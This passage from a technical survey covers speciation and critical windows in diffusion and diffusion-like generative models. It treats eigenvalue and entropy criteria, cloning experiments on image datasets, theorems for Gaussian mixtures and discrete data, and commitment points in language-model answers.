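They support the rule by comparing the variance from the data with the variance from the noise. Noising multiplies the data covariance by $e^{-2t}$ and adds a variance of $1 - e^{-2t}$ in every direction, so the data contribute $\Lambda e^{-2t}$ along the leading eigenvector. The two classes form separate clouds while this contribution exceeds the noise variance, and merge once it falls below. Because generation reverses noising, the sampler's trajectories must separate where the forward trajectories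 merge. The two contributions are equal when σ = √Λ. Lu and Tang (2026), in *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance*, obtain this value as $t_S = \tfrac12\log(1+\Lambda)$. The rule above leaves out the 1, which makes little difference when Λ is large.

The high-noise argument expands the log-density of the noised data in powers of $e^{-t}$, as in Landau's theory of magnets. For data with mean zero, the quadratic part is $-\tfrac12 x^{\top}(I - e^{-2t}C_0)\,x$, where $C_0$ is the data covariance. At very high noise, $I - e^{-2t}C_0$ is close to the identity, and the density has a single peak. As the noise decreases, the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix, $1 - \Lambda e^{-2t}$, where $\Lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $C_0$, reaches zero at $t_S$, and the peak flattens along the corresponding eigenvector.

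That expansion stops too early to show that a split occurs. For example, the rule would assign a speciation time to a single elongated Gaussian with a large Λ and no classes. The exact curvature of that Gaussian's log-density along the long axis has magnitude $1/(1 + (\Lambda - 1)e^{-2t})$, which never reaches zero, so the density keeps one peak at every noise level. Biroli and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the data fall into two very different classes and that these classes produce the leading eigenvalue. Under those assumptions, the rule estimates where the classes separate. It does not cover every split, because speciation does not require classes with different means, according to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026).

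For photographs of lesser pandas and seashores from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, Λ is 3.05 at 16 × 16 pixels and 12.11 at 32 × 32. It grows about fourfold with four times as many pixels, which fits the assumption that Λ is proportional to $d$. For churches and conference rooms at 64 × 64 pixels, from the LSUN collection of scenes, Λ is 60.5. The predicted noise levels √Λ are about 1.7, 3.5 and 7.8, far below the 100 of the worked example, because the two classes differ little in any one pixel. When Biroli and colleagues cloned runs of models trained on these images, φ changed around the predicted times.

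### A factor of nine in noise at any d

Adding dimensions only moves the two points further apart, so the window spans the same ratio of noise levels as it does for two numbers on a line. The accuracy of the best guess of which point a sample came from rises from 60% to 99% as the noise falls about ninefold. For $d = 10{,}000$ dimensions and μ = 1, the window runs from σ ≈ 395 to σ ≈ 43.

In continuous time the window is 2.2 units long for every $d$, and Biroli and colleagues describe it as "of order one". If the LSUN classes behaved like two tight clusters with Λ = 60.5, the accuracy would rise from 60% at σ ≈ 31 to 99% at σ ≈ 3.3. About 1.2 units of time would then remain, which is less than the length of the window.

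The claim of a phase transition depends on dividing $t$ by $t_S$. Let $u = t/t_S$ and take μ = 1. The squared ratio $(\sqrt d/\sigma)^2$, which determines how well the clusters can be told apart, is then about $d^{\,1-u}$. As $d$ grows with $u$ fixed, this ratio goes to infinity if $u < 1$, so φ tends to 1, and to zero if $u > 1$, so φ tends to ½. In the limit, φ as a function of $u$ is a step at $u = 1$.

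The window narrows very slowly relative to $t_S$ as $d$ grows. The interval of 2.2 units is 96% of $t_S$ at $d = 100$, 48% at $d = 10{,}000$ and 32% at $d = 1{,}000{,}000$. It is a tenth of $t_S$ only at $d \approx 2 \times 10^{19}$, far more dimensions than any image has.

Probability theorists call the same effect "cutoff". *Universal cutoff for Dyson Ornstein Uhlenbeck process* (Boursier, Chafaï and Labbé, 2021) includes the case of the noising process started from a single point. In high dimension, the distance between the distribution and pure noise stays close to its maximum until shortly before a critical time and is almost zero shortly after it. With the noise scaled as in the present model, the critical time is the logarithm of the starting distance from the origin, which is $\tfrac12\log d$ for a point at distance √d. The definition of cutoff only requires the change to happen within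 a small fraction of the critical time. Since the critical time grows with the dimension, a change that takes a fixed amount of time, as speciation does, still counts as a cutoff.

### Choosing a clock

Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, repeat the calculation using the noise level σ as the time variable, as variance-exploding models do. Speciation then happens at σ of order √d. After rescaling to $u = \sigma/\sqrt d$, the squared ratio becomes $1/u^2$, so the curve has the same shape for every $d$. Without the rescaling, the window widens in proportion to √d. Handke and colleagues write that the practical significance of the difference is "unclear".

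The two clocks describe the same process, so the sharpening cannot be a property of the data alone. In the Curie–Weiss magnet, the range of temperatures over which the magnetisation curve is rounded shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, which for $N = 10{,}000$ atoms is about one per cent of the critical temperature. Replacing temperature by its logarithm would not change this scaling, because the range shrinks around a fixed temperature. In the cluster model, however, the critical noise level grows without bound as $d$ increases. Dividing σ by √d keeps it fixed, but then the window no longer shrinks.

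Dividing by $t_S$ is still informative, because $t_S$ is the distance in log σ from σ ≈ √d, where the clusters separate, to σ ≈ 1, where the noise is as strong as the variation inside a cluster. When the window is small relative to $t_S$, the choice of cluster ends long before the details begin to form. For $d = 10{,}000$ and μ = $s$ = 1, the choice is 99% settled at σ ≈ 43, so the noise must fall another 43-fold before it matches the spread of a cluster. This gap grows with $d$ on every clock, and it is the better-founded part of the claim.

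As the dimension grows, the window becomes separated from the rest of the run, but its width stays the same when measured as a ratio of noise levels. This ratio does not depend on how time is parameterized.

The choice of clock determines where a sampler's steps fall. *Optimizing Noise Schedules of Generative Models in High Dimensions* (Aranguri, Biroli and colleagues, 2025) studies this for the deterministic sampler, using a progress variable τ that runs from 0 at pure noise to 1 at clean data. In the variance-preserving version, the sample is $(1-\tau)z + \tau x_0$, so σ = (1−τ)/τ. In the variance-exploding version, the noise term is √d times larger. The table shows the length of the interval between 60% and 99% accuracy on each clock, for μ = $s$ = 1.

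| Clock | $d$ = 100 | $d$ = 10,000 | $d$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ at 60% and at 99% | 39 and 4.2 | 395 and 43 | 3,947 and 430 |
| length in σ/√d | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| length in $t$ | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| length in $t/t_S$ | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| length in τ, variance-preserving | 0.17 | 0.020 | 0.0021 |
| length in τ, variance-exploding | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With equal steps in τ, a variance-preserving sampler in high dimension passes the whole window in its first step or two. If the clusters are unequal, it then samples them in the wrong proportions. Suppose 80% of the data lie in the positive cluster and $d$ is a million. The data mean then lies 600 units from the origin along $m$, and a first step of length 0.01 moves every sample about 6 units towards it. The random part of the sample's position along $m$ has a standard deviation of only 1, so practically every sample lands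 on the positive side and stays there, and the smaller cluster disappears from the output. Aranguri and colleagues prove that this happens in the limit of large $d$ for any fixed number of equal steps. With two equal clusters, the data mean is zero and the starting noise still sends half the samples each way, so the error would go unnoticed.

The variance-exploding sampler with equal steps has the opposite fault. Half of its run falls inside the window, so it gets the proportions of the two clusters right. But the spread within each cluster forms at noise levels near 1, which occupy only about the last $1/\sqrt d$ fraction of the run. If the sampler steps over these levels, it produces clusters with no width.

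Aranguri and colleagues fix both samplers by spending half of the steps on choosing the cluster and half on the details. The number of steps needed then no longer grows with $d$, whereas the variance-preserving sampler with equal steps would need on the order of $\sqrt{d}$. In a simulation with $d$ = 1,000,000 and 100 steps, the fixed variance-exploding sampler chose the cluster in the first half of the run and kept it in the second. The schedule of Ho and colleagues moves slowly near the start, as the fixed variance-preserving schedule does.

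Face models show a similar pattern. Aranguri and colleagues took two existing models trained on 30,000 celebrity portraits, one variance-preserving and one variance-exploding, and generated 7,500 images for each number of steps. They judged broad features by comparing the mix of races that a classifier found in the output with the mix in the training set, and fine features by counting images in which a detector found no face. More steps improved only the racial mix in the variance-preserving model and only the faces in the variance-exploding model. The two classifiers are rough measures, and the models differ in more than their noise schedules, but the result agrees with the cluster calculation.

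### Collapse onto a training example

A model that has learned the exact score of a finite training set must end each run on one of the training examples. Biroli and colleagues call the point at which a trajectory becomes tied to one example the collapse time, and they find it by comparing volumes. In high dimension, a distribution with entropy $S$ fills a region of volume about $e^S$. Noise of a given level surrounds each of the $n$ training examples with a ball, and the true noised distribution fills some region of its own. At high noise the balls overlap and cover the region, so many examples could lie behind a given noisy sample. Collapse begins when the total volume of the balls, which is $n$ times the volume of one, falls to that of the region. For the two clusters, this happens at

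$$t_C = \frac12\log\!\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{n^{2/d}-1}\right), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sigma_C = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n^{2/d}-1}}.$$

With $d = 10{,}000$, $s = 1$ and a million examples, collapse comes at σ ≈ 19, soon after the choice of cluster. Delaying it until σ = 1 would take $2^{5000}$ examples. The formula for collapse does not include the distance between the clusters, so one can in principle move speciation without moving collapse. Lu and Tang accelerate speciation without changing the collapse time by adding a rotating component to the drift of the noising process.

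Biroli and colleagues tested the criterion on images using small training sets, 2,000 pictures from ImageNet or 200 from LSUN, because their network could not reproduce the exact score with larger ones. They cloned runs and recorded how often both copies ended on the same training picture. They also recorded the last time at which each run's nearest training picture changed. The two measurements agreed with each other and with the entropy criterion. A model trained on 40,000 LSUN pictures produced new images instead. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) attributes most of this avoidance of memorisation to the training dynamics. Below a certain number of training examples $n$, the network memorises. Above a much larger number, which depends on the network and the data, it lacks the capacity to memorise. Between the two, it generalises if training stops early enough. The paper also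 finds that the training time at which memorisation begins grows in proportion to $n$, so a large data set leaves ample time to stop. Speciation does not depend on the training set being finite, because it already follows from the score of the true distribution. But Biroli and colleagues warn that the smoothing that prevents collapse could distort the score at high noise, and a model would then generate realistic images in the wrong proportions.

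## Results for general mixtures and for discrete data

Real image datasets rarely consist of two round clusters. Pictures of animals divide into cats and dogs, the cats divide by colour, and none of these groups is Gaussian. Since 2024, several research teams have proved results about critical windows with fewer and fewer assumptions about the data. Well-separated groups always have a window, but its width can differ from the ninefold width found for two clusters.

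### Noising a group until it becomes a larger one

Li and Chen assume that the data distribution is a weighted mixture of $K$ components. They define a feature as a group of components, such as "cat" for all the components made up of cat pictures. They apply the forward-backward test to a whole small group at once, say brown cats, using the stochastic sampler for the full data set. After very little noise the result is another brown cat, and after a great deal it is a random draw from the whole data set. In between, there may be a range of noising times for which the results are distributed like cats of every colour.

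Total variation distance (TV) makes "distributed like" exact. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If a sample is equally likely to come from either, the best guess of its source is right with probability $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. Write $p_t^S$ for the distribution of group $S$ after noising for time $t$, and let $S_{\text{init}}$ be the small group and $S_{\text{target}}$ the larger one that contains it. For a tolerance ε, Li and Chen define

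- $T_{\text{lower}}$, the first time at which $\mathrm{TV}(p_t^{S_{\text{init}}}, p_t^{S_{\text{target}}}) \le \varepsilon$;
- $T_{\text{upper}}$, the last time at which $\mathrm{TV}(p_t^i, p_t^j) \ge 1-\varepsilon^2/2$ for every component $i$ inside the target group and every $j$ outside it.

By $T_{\text{lower}}$, the noise has erased the difference between brown cats and other cats, but it doesn't mix cats with anything else until after $T_{\text{upper}}$. The theorem states that for any $t$ between these two times, the output matches the target group up to an error proportional to ε.

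This interval is a plateau in which the sample is already committed to "cat" but not yet to a colour. The animal is determined at higher noise, before the plateau, and the colour at lower noise, after it. Li and Chen use "critical window" for the plateau in their theory and for the steep part of the curve in their experiments, which makes the two easy to confuse.

Two distances set the edges of the plateau. For Gaussian components with unit variance,

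$$T_{\text{lower}} = \ln w + \ln\frac1\varepsilon, \qquad T_{\text{upper}} = \ln\Delta - \ln 4 - \tfrac12\ln\ln\frac{R^2\sqrt{KW}}{\varepsilon^2\Delta^2}.$$

Here $w$ is the largest distance from a centre in the small group to a centre in the target group, and Δ is the smallest distance from a centre in the target group to one outside it. $R$ is the largest distance of any centre from the origin, and $W$ is the ratio of the largest component weight to the smallest. Since σ is close to $e^t$ at high noise, the plateau runs from about $w/\varepsilon$ to somewhat below Δ/4. It exists only if the target group is compact relative to its distance from the other centres.

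The proof has two steps. First, noise both the small group and the target group to time $t$. Their distributions are now within ε of each other, and running the same sampler on both cannot make them easier to tell apart. Second, start from the noised target group and compare the full sampler with one that knows only the target group, which would reproduce that group exactly. At any point $x$, the two scores differ by

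$$P(\text{outside}\mid x)\,\bigl(\text{score of the target group} - \text{score of the rest}\bigr).$$

Below $T_{\text{upper}}$, the probability in front is tiny for almost every sample. Girsanov's theorem bounds the distance between two random processes by the accumulated squared difference of their drifts, so this small probability gives a bound on the distance between the outputs.

The second step assumes that each component is strongly log-concave, meaning that its log-density curves downwards at least as fast as some Gaussian's in every direction, so it has a single peak and thin tails. It also assumes that the scores are smooth and that certain fourth moments are bounded.

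### How loose the bounds are

In the general theorem, the error is ε multiplied by $K^2$ and by a factor containing the square of the fourth moment of the data. In $d$ dimensions that moment grows like $d^2$, so the factor grows at least like $d^4$. At $d = 10{,}000$, ε would have to be below $10^{-16}$ for the theorem to guarantee anything. The general estimate of $T_{\text{upper}}$ also loses $\tfrac12\ln d$. For the two clusters in the last section, whose centres are $2\sqrt d$ apart, it gives a negative time, which is uninformative. The Gaussian formulas above avoid both problems, and Li and Chen say the most immediate next step is to remove this loss for other shapes.

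Their synthetic test shows that even the Gaussian formulas leave the outcome undetermined over wide ranges of noise levels. They put four unit-variance Gaussians on a line, at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100, and ran the forward-backward test from the second one. With ε = 0.1, the formulas give four thresholds, at σ ≈ 13, 2,000, 3,800 and 300,000. Points noised to below the first threshold returned to their own cluster, points noised to between the second and third were shared between the two clusters on the left, and points noised beyond the fourth spread over all four.

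The predictions are correct, but the ranges they give are much wider than the windows themselves. Two neighbouring clusters 200 apart have the same separation as the two clusters in the 10,000-dimensional example above, so their actual window is the same ninefold range, σ ≈ 43 to 395. The formulas place it only within a 150-fold range. They also guarantee a plateau in this set-up only if the two pairs are roughly 80 times as far apart as the clusters within a pair.

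The theorem can be applied repeatedly to components that form a tree, for example with animals at the top, species below and colours below that. Noising a brown cat for longer before denoising it then yields samples from successively larger groups. Each level must be much more widely spaced than the one below it, so the tree's height grows only like the square root of $\ln R$.

### Cars and laboratory technicians in Stable Diffusion

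Li and Chen also looked for critical windows in Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model. They generated 250 images of a car in an empty street, using 500 sampling steps. They then noised each image to a step between 350 and 490, denoised it and compared the result with the original. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, to select one of three captions for each of three features: background, size and colour.

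Agreement on the background fell by 25% between steps 480 and 490 (σ ≈ 11.6 to 13.0 on the model's standard schedule). Agreement on size fell by 15% between σ ≈ 10.3 and 13.0. Agreement on colour changed less sharply, between σ ≈ 8.3 and 10.3. Li and Chen conclude that the model selects size and background before colour, as their hierarchy would suggest. The evidence is thin, because the prompt had already asked for a brightly coloured car and a black and white background, which limited how much the images could differ. The schedule also ends at σ ≈ 14.6, so it misses any part of the change at higher σ.

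The other experiment used 200 portraits of laboratory technicians and 100 sampling steps. Agreement on gender, again judged by CLIP, fell from over 80% to roughly 50% between steps 80 and 84, or σ ≈ 5.1 to 6.2. Two Gaussian clusters cannot produce such a steep fall. In that model, the noise must triple for agreement between clones to fall from 0.80 to 0.55, but here agreement fell further while the noise rose by a fifth. Either the learned score or the way text-to-image models strengthen a prompt could be responsible, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

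### A theorem for any process that gradually reveals a sample

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) does not require Gaussian noise, log-concavity or stochastic calculus. It considers any clean sample $X$ and a series of observations $Y_t$, each made by corrupting the previous one without further use of $X$. Information about $X$ therefore cannot increase along the series, and a generative model runs the series backwards. The corruption can be adding Gaussian noise, masking words of a text at random, or deleting words one at a time from the end. Reversing the deletion gives an ordinary language model, which writes one word at a time. Models that produce an image in a single pass, such as generative adversarial networks, do not fit this framework.

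Their theorem resembles the earlier one. Let $T_{\text{end}}$ be the first time at which the noised small group is within ε of the noised target group, and $T_{\text{start}}$ the last time at which the noised target group as a whole is at least $1-\varepsilon^2$ away from the rest. For every $t$ between them, the distance between the output of the forward-backward test and the target group is at most

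$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\max(1,W)}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $W$ is now the total weight outside the target group divided by the weight inside it. For $W = 1$ the factor is 1.7, whatever the dimension or the shape of the groups.

The first half of the proof is the same as before. For the second half, take a noisy sample $y$ from the target group. The full sampler picks a clean original according to its probability given $y$, and a sampler restricted to the target group does the same among that group's members. Their output distributions differ by at most the probability, given $y$, that the original lies outside the group. On average, this probability is at most $\max(1,W)$ times $\tfrac12\sqrt{1-\mathrm{TV}^2}$, where TV is the distance between the target group and the rest. When $\mathrm{TV} \ge 1-\varepsilon^2$, the factor $\tfrac12\sqrt{1-\mathrm{TV}^2}$ is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$.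 The argument does not depend on how the corruption works.

Li and colleagues then define the critical window as the transition itself. Take a group $S_{\text{before}}$ and a smaller group $S_{\text{after}}$ inside it. The window runs between two times:

- $T_{\text{before}}$ is the first time at which $S_{\text{after}}$ is within ε of $S_{\text{before}}$, while $S_{\text{before}}$ is still at least $1-\varepsilon^2$ away from everything else;
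- $T_{\text{after}}$ is the last time at which $S_{\text{after}}$ is still at least $1-\varepsilon^2$ away from everything else.

The names follow the order of generation, which runs from large $t$ to small. At $T_{\text{before}}$ the sample has committed to the larger group but contains no information about the smaller one, and by $T_{\text{after}}$ it has committed to the smaller one.

If $S_{\text{before}}$ is the whole data set, any two groups that start out distinct and end up merged have a window in this sense, because the distance between them can only fall as noise is added and must cross both thresholds. A window therefore exists almost automatically, even without symmetry between the groups. Its existence does not imply a phase transition, so its width is the informative quantity.

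For two unit-variance Gaussians centred at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, the bounds are

$$T_{\text{before}} = \ln\|\mu\| + \ln 2 + \ln\frac1\varepsilon, \qquad T_{\text{after}} = \ln\|\mu\| - \ln\ln\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The window lies around $\ln\|\mu\|$, and its width depends only on ε. With ε = 0.1 the width is 4.4 units of time, a 78-fold change in noise. The exact thresholds for the same tolerance lie at σ ≈ 3.9‖μ‖ and 0.39‖μ‖, a tenfold change. The proof thus gives a constant width, as in the two-cluster calculation, but its noise ratio is almost eight times too large. The width also stays bounded as $d$ grows for any fixed number of Gaussians with randomly placed centres, whereas the 2024 bound still grew like $\ln\ln d$.

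In the second example, the data are two equally likely sequences of +1s and −1s that differ in $H$ places. The forward process masks each position independently with probability $t$. The two sequences can be told apart with certainty unless all $H$ differing positions are masked, which happens with probability $t^H$, so the distance between their noised distributions is $1 - t^H$. The window has edges $T_{\text{after}} = \varepsilon^{2/H}$ and $T_{\text{before}} = (1-\varepsilon)^{1/H}$.

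| Places that differ ($H$) | $T_{\text{after}}$ (share masked) | $T_{\text{before}}$ (share masked) | Width | Differing places visible on average, at $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.631 | 0.990 | 0.36 | 0.11 and 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.9989 | 0.044 | 0.11 and 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.9954 | 0.9999 | 0.0045 | 0.11 and 4.6 |

The table uses ε = 0.1. As a share of the masking scale, the window shrinks in proportion to $1/H$, but this is again partly due to how time is measured. Measured by the number of visible differing positions, the window always runs from about 0.1 to 4 or 5. In a single run, a sampler that uncovers one position at a time has even odds until the first differing position appears, which settles the outcome in one step. In a Gaussian sampler, the odds shift gradually toward one side.

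In the language-model experiments, Li and colleagues cut off the end of a finished answer, let the model write it again, and recorded how often the final answer stayed the same. On a prompt with five fill-in-the-blank questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's chance of repeating its earlier answers changed exactly where the text first identified each choice, as the theory predicts. The researchers then tested three small models on seven reasoning benchmarks, with 400 questions per benchmark and 100 rewrites at each cut, and counted a window wherever the chance of the same answer jumped by more than 0.5 between neighbouring cuts. On the MATH benchmark, such jumps occurred in 42.2% of Llama's answers, 30.2% of Phi-3's and 16.6% of Qwen-2.5's. Answers with a jump were correct less often, by 73 percentage points for Llama on the easier ARC questions but by only 3 for Qwen on AQuA. This comparison doesn't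 show whether the jumps cause mistakes or are just more common on hard questions.

### Classes with the same mean

The theorems above apply however the groups differ, but they do not give the noise level at which a given difference disappears. The eigenvalue rule of Biroli and colleagues gives that level, but it assumes that the classes have different means. *Theory of Speciation Transitions in Diffusion Models with General Class Structure* (Achilli, Benedetti and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption by defining speciation through the best possible guess of the class.

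When a sample from class $r$ is noised for time $t$, the log-ratio of its probability under class $r$ to that under class $s$ favours $r$ on average. The log-ratio also varies from sample to sample, and mistakes become common when its standard deviation is as large as its average. The speciation time of the pair is the time at which the average equals $c$ standard deviations, where $c$ sets how strict the criterion is. The criterion involves only these two classes, even if the data contain others.

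At high noise both quantities depend on just two numbers per coordinate: the squared difference between the class means, $a$, and the squared difference between the class covariance matrices, $C$. If the means differ, the average log-ratio falls as $\tfrac{d}{2}a\,e^{-2t}$ and its standard deviation as $\sqrt{da}\,e^{-t}$, and the two meet at

$$t = \tfrac12\ln d + \tfrac12\ln\frac a4 - \ln c,$$

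which is the ½ log $d$ law again. If the means are equal, both quantities fall twice as fast, and

$$t = \tfrac14\ln d + \tfrac14\ln\frac C8 - \tfrac12\ln c.$$

The critical noise level then grows as $d^{1/4}$ and no longer as $\sqrt d$.

The simplest example is a pair of Gaussians, both centred at zero, with variances $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$ in every direction. In high dimension $d$, their samples lie on two thin shells of different radius. Achilli and colleagues reduce the sampler to a single coordinate, the squared length of the sample divided by $d$, and find that its potential changes from one well to two at $t = \tfrac14\ln d + \tfrac12\ln\delta - \tfrac14\ln 3$. For $d = 10{,}000$ and δ = 0.5, that is σ ≈ 5.3. The eigenvalue rule places speciation much later in generation, at σ ≈ 1 or lower, because the two covariances average to the identity matrix, so the largest eigenvalue Λ is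 1 for any $d$.

When classes differ only in their covariance, the window is also half as wide in log σ as when they differ in their means. The best guess of the shell uses the squared length of the noisy sample and is right with probability about $\Phi\bigl(\delta\sqrt{d/2}/(1+\sigma^2)\bigr)$, so the evidence fades as 1/σ² rather than 1/σ. For the same $d$ and δ, the accuracy rises from 60% at σ ≈ 12 to 99% at σ ≈ 3.8, a threefold fall in noise. Classes with different means need a ninefold fall for the same rise.

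For classes whose potential cannot be written down, Achilli and colleagues use Ising chains, which are rows of ±1 spins where neighbours tend to agree. The strength β of that tendency differs between classes, but every spin has mean zero in every class. For an equal mixture of β = 0.5 and β = 1, the largest covariance eigenvalue stays near 5 however long the chain is, so the eigenvalue rule would again fail to capture the growth with $d$.

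They ran forward-backward tests with the exact score, starting from 10,000 chains per class, with lengths from 400 to 3,200 spins. The share of chains that returned in the wrong class began to rise where the criterion predicted. It was about 1% at the time given by $c = 3$ and about 15% at $c = 1$. In a mixture with β = 0.2, 0.3 and 1, the criterion predicts that the first two classes merge at σ ≈ 1.1 and the third joins them at σ ≈ 3.9, and the classes merged in this order in the tests. Handke and colleagues connect the same framework to the class entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the final class and changes fastest in the same window.

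### Spins that flip

Many discrete diffusion models corrupt data by switching symbols at random. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* derives the noise level at which such a model separates two classes. Each sample is a row of $d$ spins, each with mean $+m$ in one class and $-m$ in the other. The forward process flips spins until only a fraction Θ of their correlation with the clean data remains.

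When Θ is small, expanding the log-probability of the noised data gives the energy of a magnet in which spins $i$ and $j$ attract with a strength proportional to Θ² times their covariance. The unmagnetised state loses its stability when

$$\Theta^2\Lambda = 1,$$

where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix with its diagonal removed. A weakly correlated spin carries as much information as the same spin under Gaussian noise with σ = 1/Θ, so the criterion is again σ = √Λ.

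*Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* gives the speciation time as ¼ log Λ, half the value found by Biroli and colleagues. The difference comes from how time is defined. A standard noise schedule fixes the product of the factors $1-\beta_s$ over all steps. For Gaussian noise, that product is the square of the remaining signal factor, while for flipped spins it is the remaining correlation itself. The paper also treats its result as consistent with the ¼ log $d$ of the Ising chains, but the two factors of ¼ have different origins. The chains separate late, at a signal of about $d^{-1/4}$, because their means coincide, while the two-class spins separate at a signal of about $d^{-1/2}$.

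In the exact model, cloning curves for different $d$ cross at φ = 0.770 when time is divided by the speciation time, close to the 0.775 for Gaussian clusters. With a 90 to 10 mixture, they cross at 0.967. Clones in this unequal mixture already agree 82% of the time at pure noise, so by the speciation time their agreement has risen about four-fifths of the way from that starting value to 100%, compared with about half for equal classes.

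A trained network provided a partial test. On black-and-white images of the handwritten digits 1 and 8, Λ is 32.77, which predicts speciation at step 294 of 500 (Θ ≈ 0.17, comparable to σ ≈ 5.7). The runs for the two digits, ten each, separated at about that step. Because each run received its digit as a label, the plot shows when the two labels begin to produce different images, not when a run without a label commits to one digit. Cloning probabilities for three pairs of digits also crossed near the predicted time, but they were computed from the exact score of the training images, not from the network.

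### Random sets of binary strings

The sharpest result, from *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models*, concerns the choice among a random set of $M = e^{\kappa d}$ equally likely binary strings of length $d$, where κ is a constant below $\ln 2$. For κ = 0.2 and $d = 1000$, the set has about $10^{87}$ strings, a tiny fraction of the $2^{1000}$ possible ones.

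Identifying one of the $M$ strings takes $\ln M = \kappa d$ units of information. If each noisy position carries $I(t)$ units, the critical time $t^\star$ satisfies $d\,I(t^\star) = \ln M$, or $I(t^\star) = \kappa$. For corruption by random flips, the paper proves that the change happens within a distance $w$ of $t^\star$, where $w$ is of order $\sqrt{\ln d/d}$. When $t \ge t^\star + w$, noisy strings are almost indistinguishable from purely random ones, and when $t \le t^\star - w$, the best decoder almost always recovers the original. Both results hold on average over the random choice of the set, with errors smaller than any chosen power of $1/d$ if the constant in $w$ is large enough.

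| Corruption | Critical level for κ = 0.2 | Width of the window |
|---|---|---|
| random flips | about 19.5% of positions flipped | of order $\sqrt{\ln d/d}$ |
| Gaussian noise | σ ≈ 1.4 | of order $\sqrt{\ln d/d}$ |
| masking | about 29% of positions visible | of order $\ln d/d$ |

The window is wider with flips because the number of flipped positions varies by about √$d$ from one noisy string to the next, which blurs the threshold. With masking, each visible position is certainly correct and halves the number of strings that still fit. Ten more visible positions cut the candidates by a factor of about 1,000, so a handful is enough to go from near-total ignorance to near-certainty.

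This window narrows as $d$ grows, unlike the window between two clusters. The critical level stays at a fixed σ while the width around it goes to zero, so no smooth reparametrization of time that is independent of $d$ can undo the sharpening. The strings are more like the training examples in the collapse calculation than like two classes. Collapse also has a fixed critical noise level when the number of examples grows exponentially with $d$, but a choice between two classes is not guaranteed to have one.

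The narrow window makes generation harder. The paper analyzes a sampler that is not given κ and whose approximate score may be uninformative outside the window, so it must search for the right noise level. For flips and Gaussian noise, about √$d$ network evaluations suffice, up to logarithmic factors. With masking, any sampler needs about $d$ evaluations for a worst-case score of comparable accuracy.

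### Overlapping classes and learned scores

All these results require classes that are distinct in the clean data. With ε = 0.1, the definition of Li and colleagues requires a distance of at least 0.99 between a class and the rest, so if the two groups are equally common, the best classifier must be right at least 99.5% of the time. If it reaches only 90% on clean images, as can happen with similar kinds of clothing, $T_{\text{after}}$ does not exist and the theorem does not apply. Achilli and colleagues likewise require that one can assign a typical sample to its class with certainty as $d$ grows, even after adding a little noise. Their formulas also assume that correlations within a class extend over a finite distance.

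Features that vary continuously fall outside the theory for the same reason. Li and Chen point out that an orange car should need less noise to turn red or yellow than to turn purple, and no threshold separates "orange" from neighbouring colours.

The proofs also use the exact score and the stochastic sampler. Li and Chen, as well as Li and colleagues, avoid the problem of training errors by treating the distribution the model generates as the data distribution. If each class in the model is within δ/2 of the true class in total variation, a hierarchy that holds for the true data with tolerance ε holds for the model with tolerance $\varepsilon + \sqrt\delta$. This approach still assumes that the model exactly reverses its own noising process, but a network trained separately at each noise level may not match a single data distribution across all levels.

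According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, a small error in the score moves the speciation time, to first order, only through its component along the direction in which the classes split. If the classes are cats and dogs, for example, an error in texture doesn't shift the window unless it has a component along the direction that separates cats from dogs.

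## Image models trained on two classes: cloned runs and late starts

The proofs above apply to a sampler with the exact score of a known distribution. Two early studies tested for the same behaviour in trained image models. Raya and Ambrogioni skipped the first part of the run and measured how much the quality of the finished images fell. A year later, Biroli and colleagues cloned partly denoised images and recorded the class in which each copy ended. Only the cloning method measures commitment, because the late-start method infers a critical noise level from image quality, which can fall for other reasons.

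### Cloned runs on five data sets

Biroli and colleagues trained a separate U-Net, a network that processes an image at several resolutions, on each of five small data sets with two balanced and very different classes. Each U-Net had 25.7 million parameters and used the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues. Biroli and colleagues measured φ with the cloning test, labelling the finished clones with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier that they retrained for each pair of classes. Its accuracy on test images was 95% for LSUN and over 99% for the other data sets.

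The eigenvalue rule predicts the speciation time from Λ, the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance. Its condition, $\Lambda e^{-2t_S} = 1$, corresponds exactly to σ = √(Λ − 1), slightly below the √Λ used earlier.

| Classes | Training images | Dimensions | Λ | Predicted $t_S$ | Same in σ | Step (of 1000) | σ if the rule used 2Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10,000 | 1,024 | 7.66 | 1.02 | 2.6 | 447 | 3.8 |
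| horses and cars (CIFAR-10) | 3,000 | 3,072 | 16.72 | 1.41 | 4.0 | 526 | 5.7 |
| lesser pandas and seashores (ImageNet, 16 pixels) | 2,000 | 768 | 3.05 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 330 | 2.3 |
| lesser pandas and seashores (ImageNet, 32 pixels) | 2,000 | 3,072 | 12.11 | 1.25 | 3.3 | 495 | 4.8 |
| churches and conference rooms (LSUN, 64 pixels) | 40,000 | 12,288 | 60.52 | 2.05 | 7.7 | 636 | 11.0 |

In all five models, φ rose from ½ at high noise to 1 at low noise. The five curves nearly coincide when plotted against $t/t_S$, and Biroli and colleagues take this "remarkable similarity" as evidence of a common phenomenon.

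The rise in φ alone is weak evidence. Bozorgnia (2026), in *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem*, proves that with an exact score, φ never falls as the noise decreases, for any classes that do not overlap in the clean data. The two end values of φ are also fixed in advance, so the experiment can only test where φ rises and how steeply.

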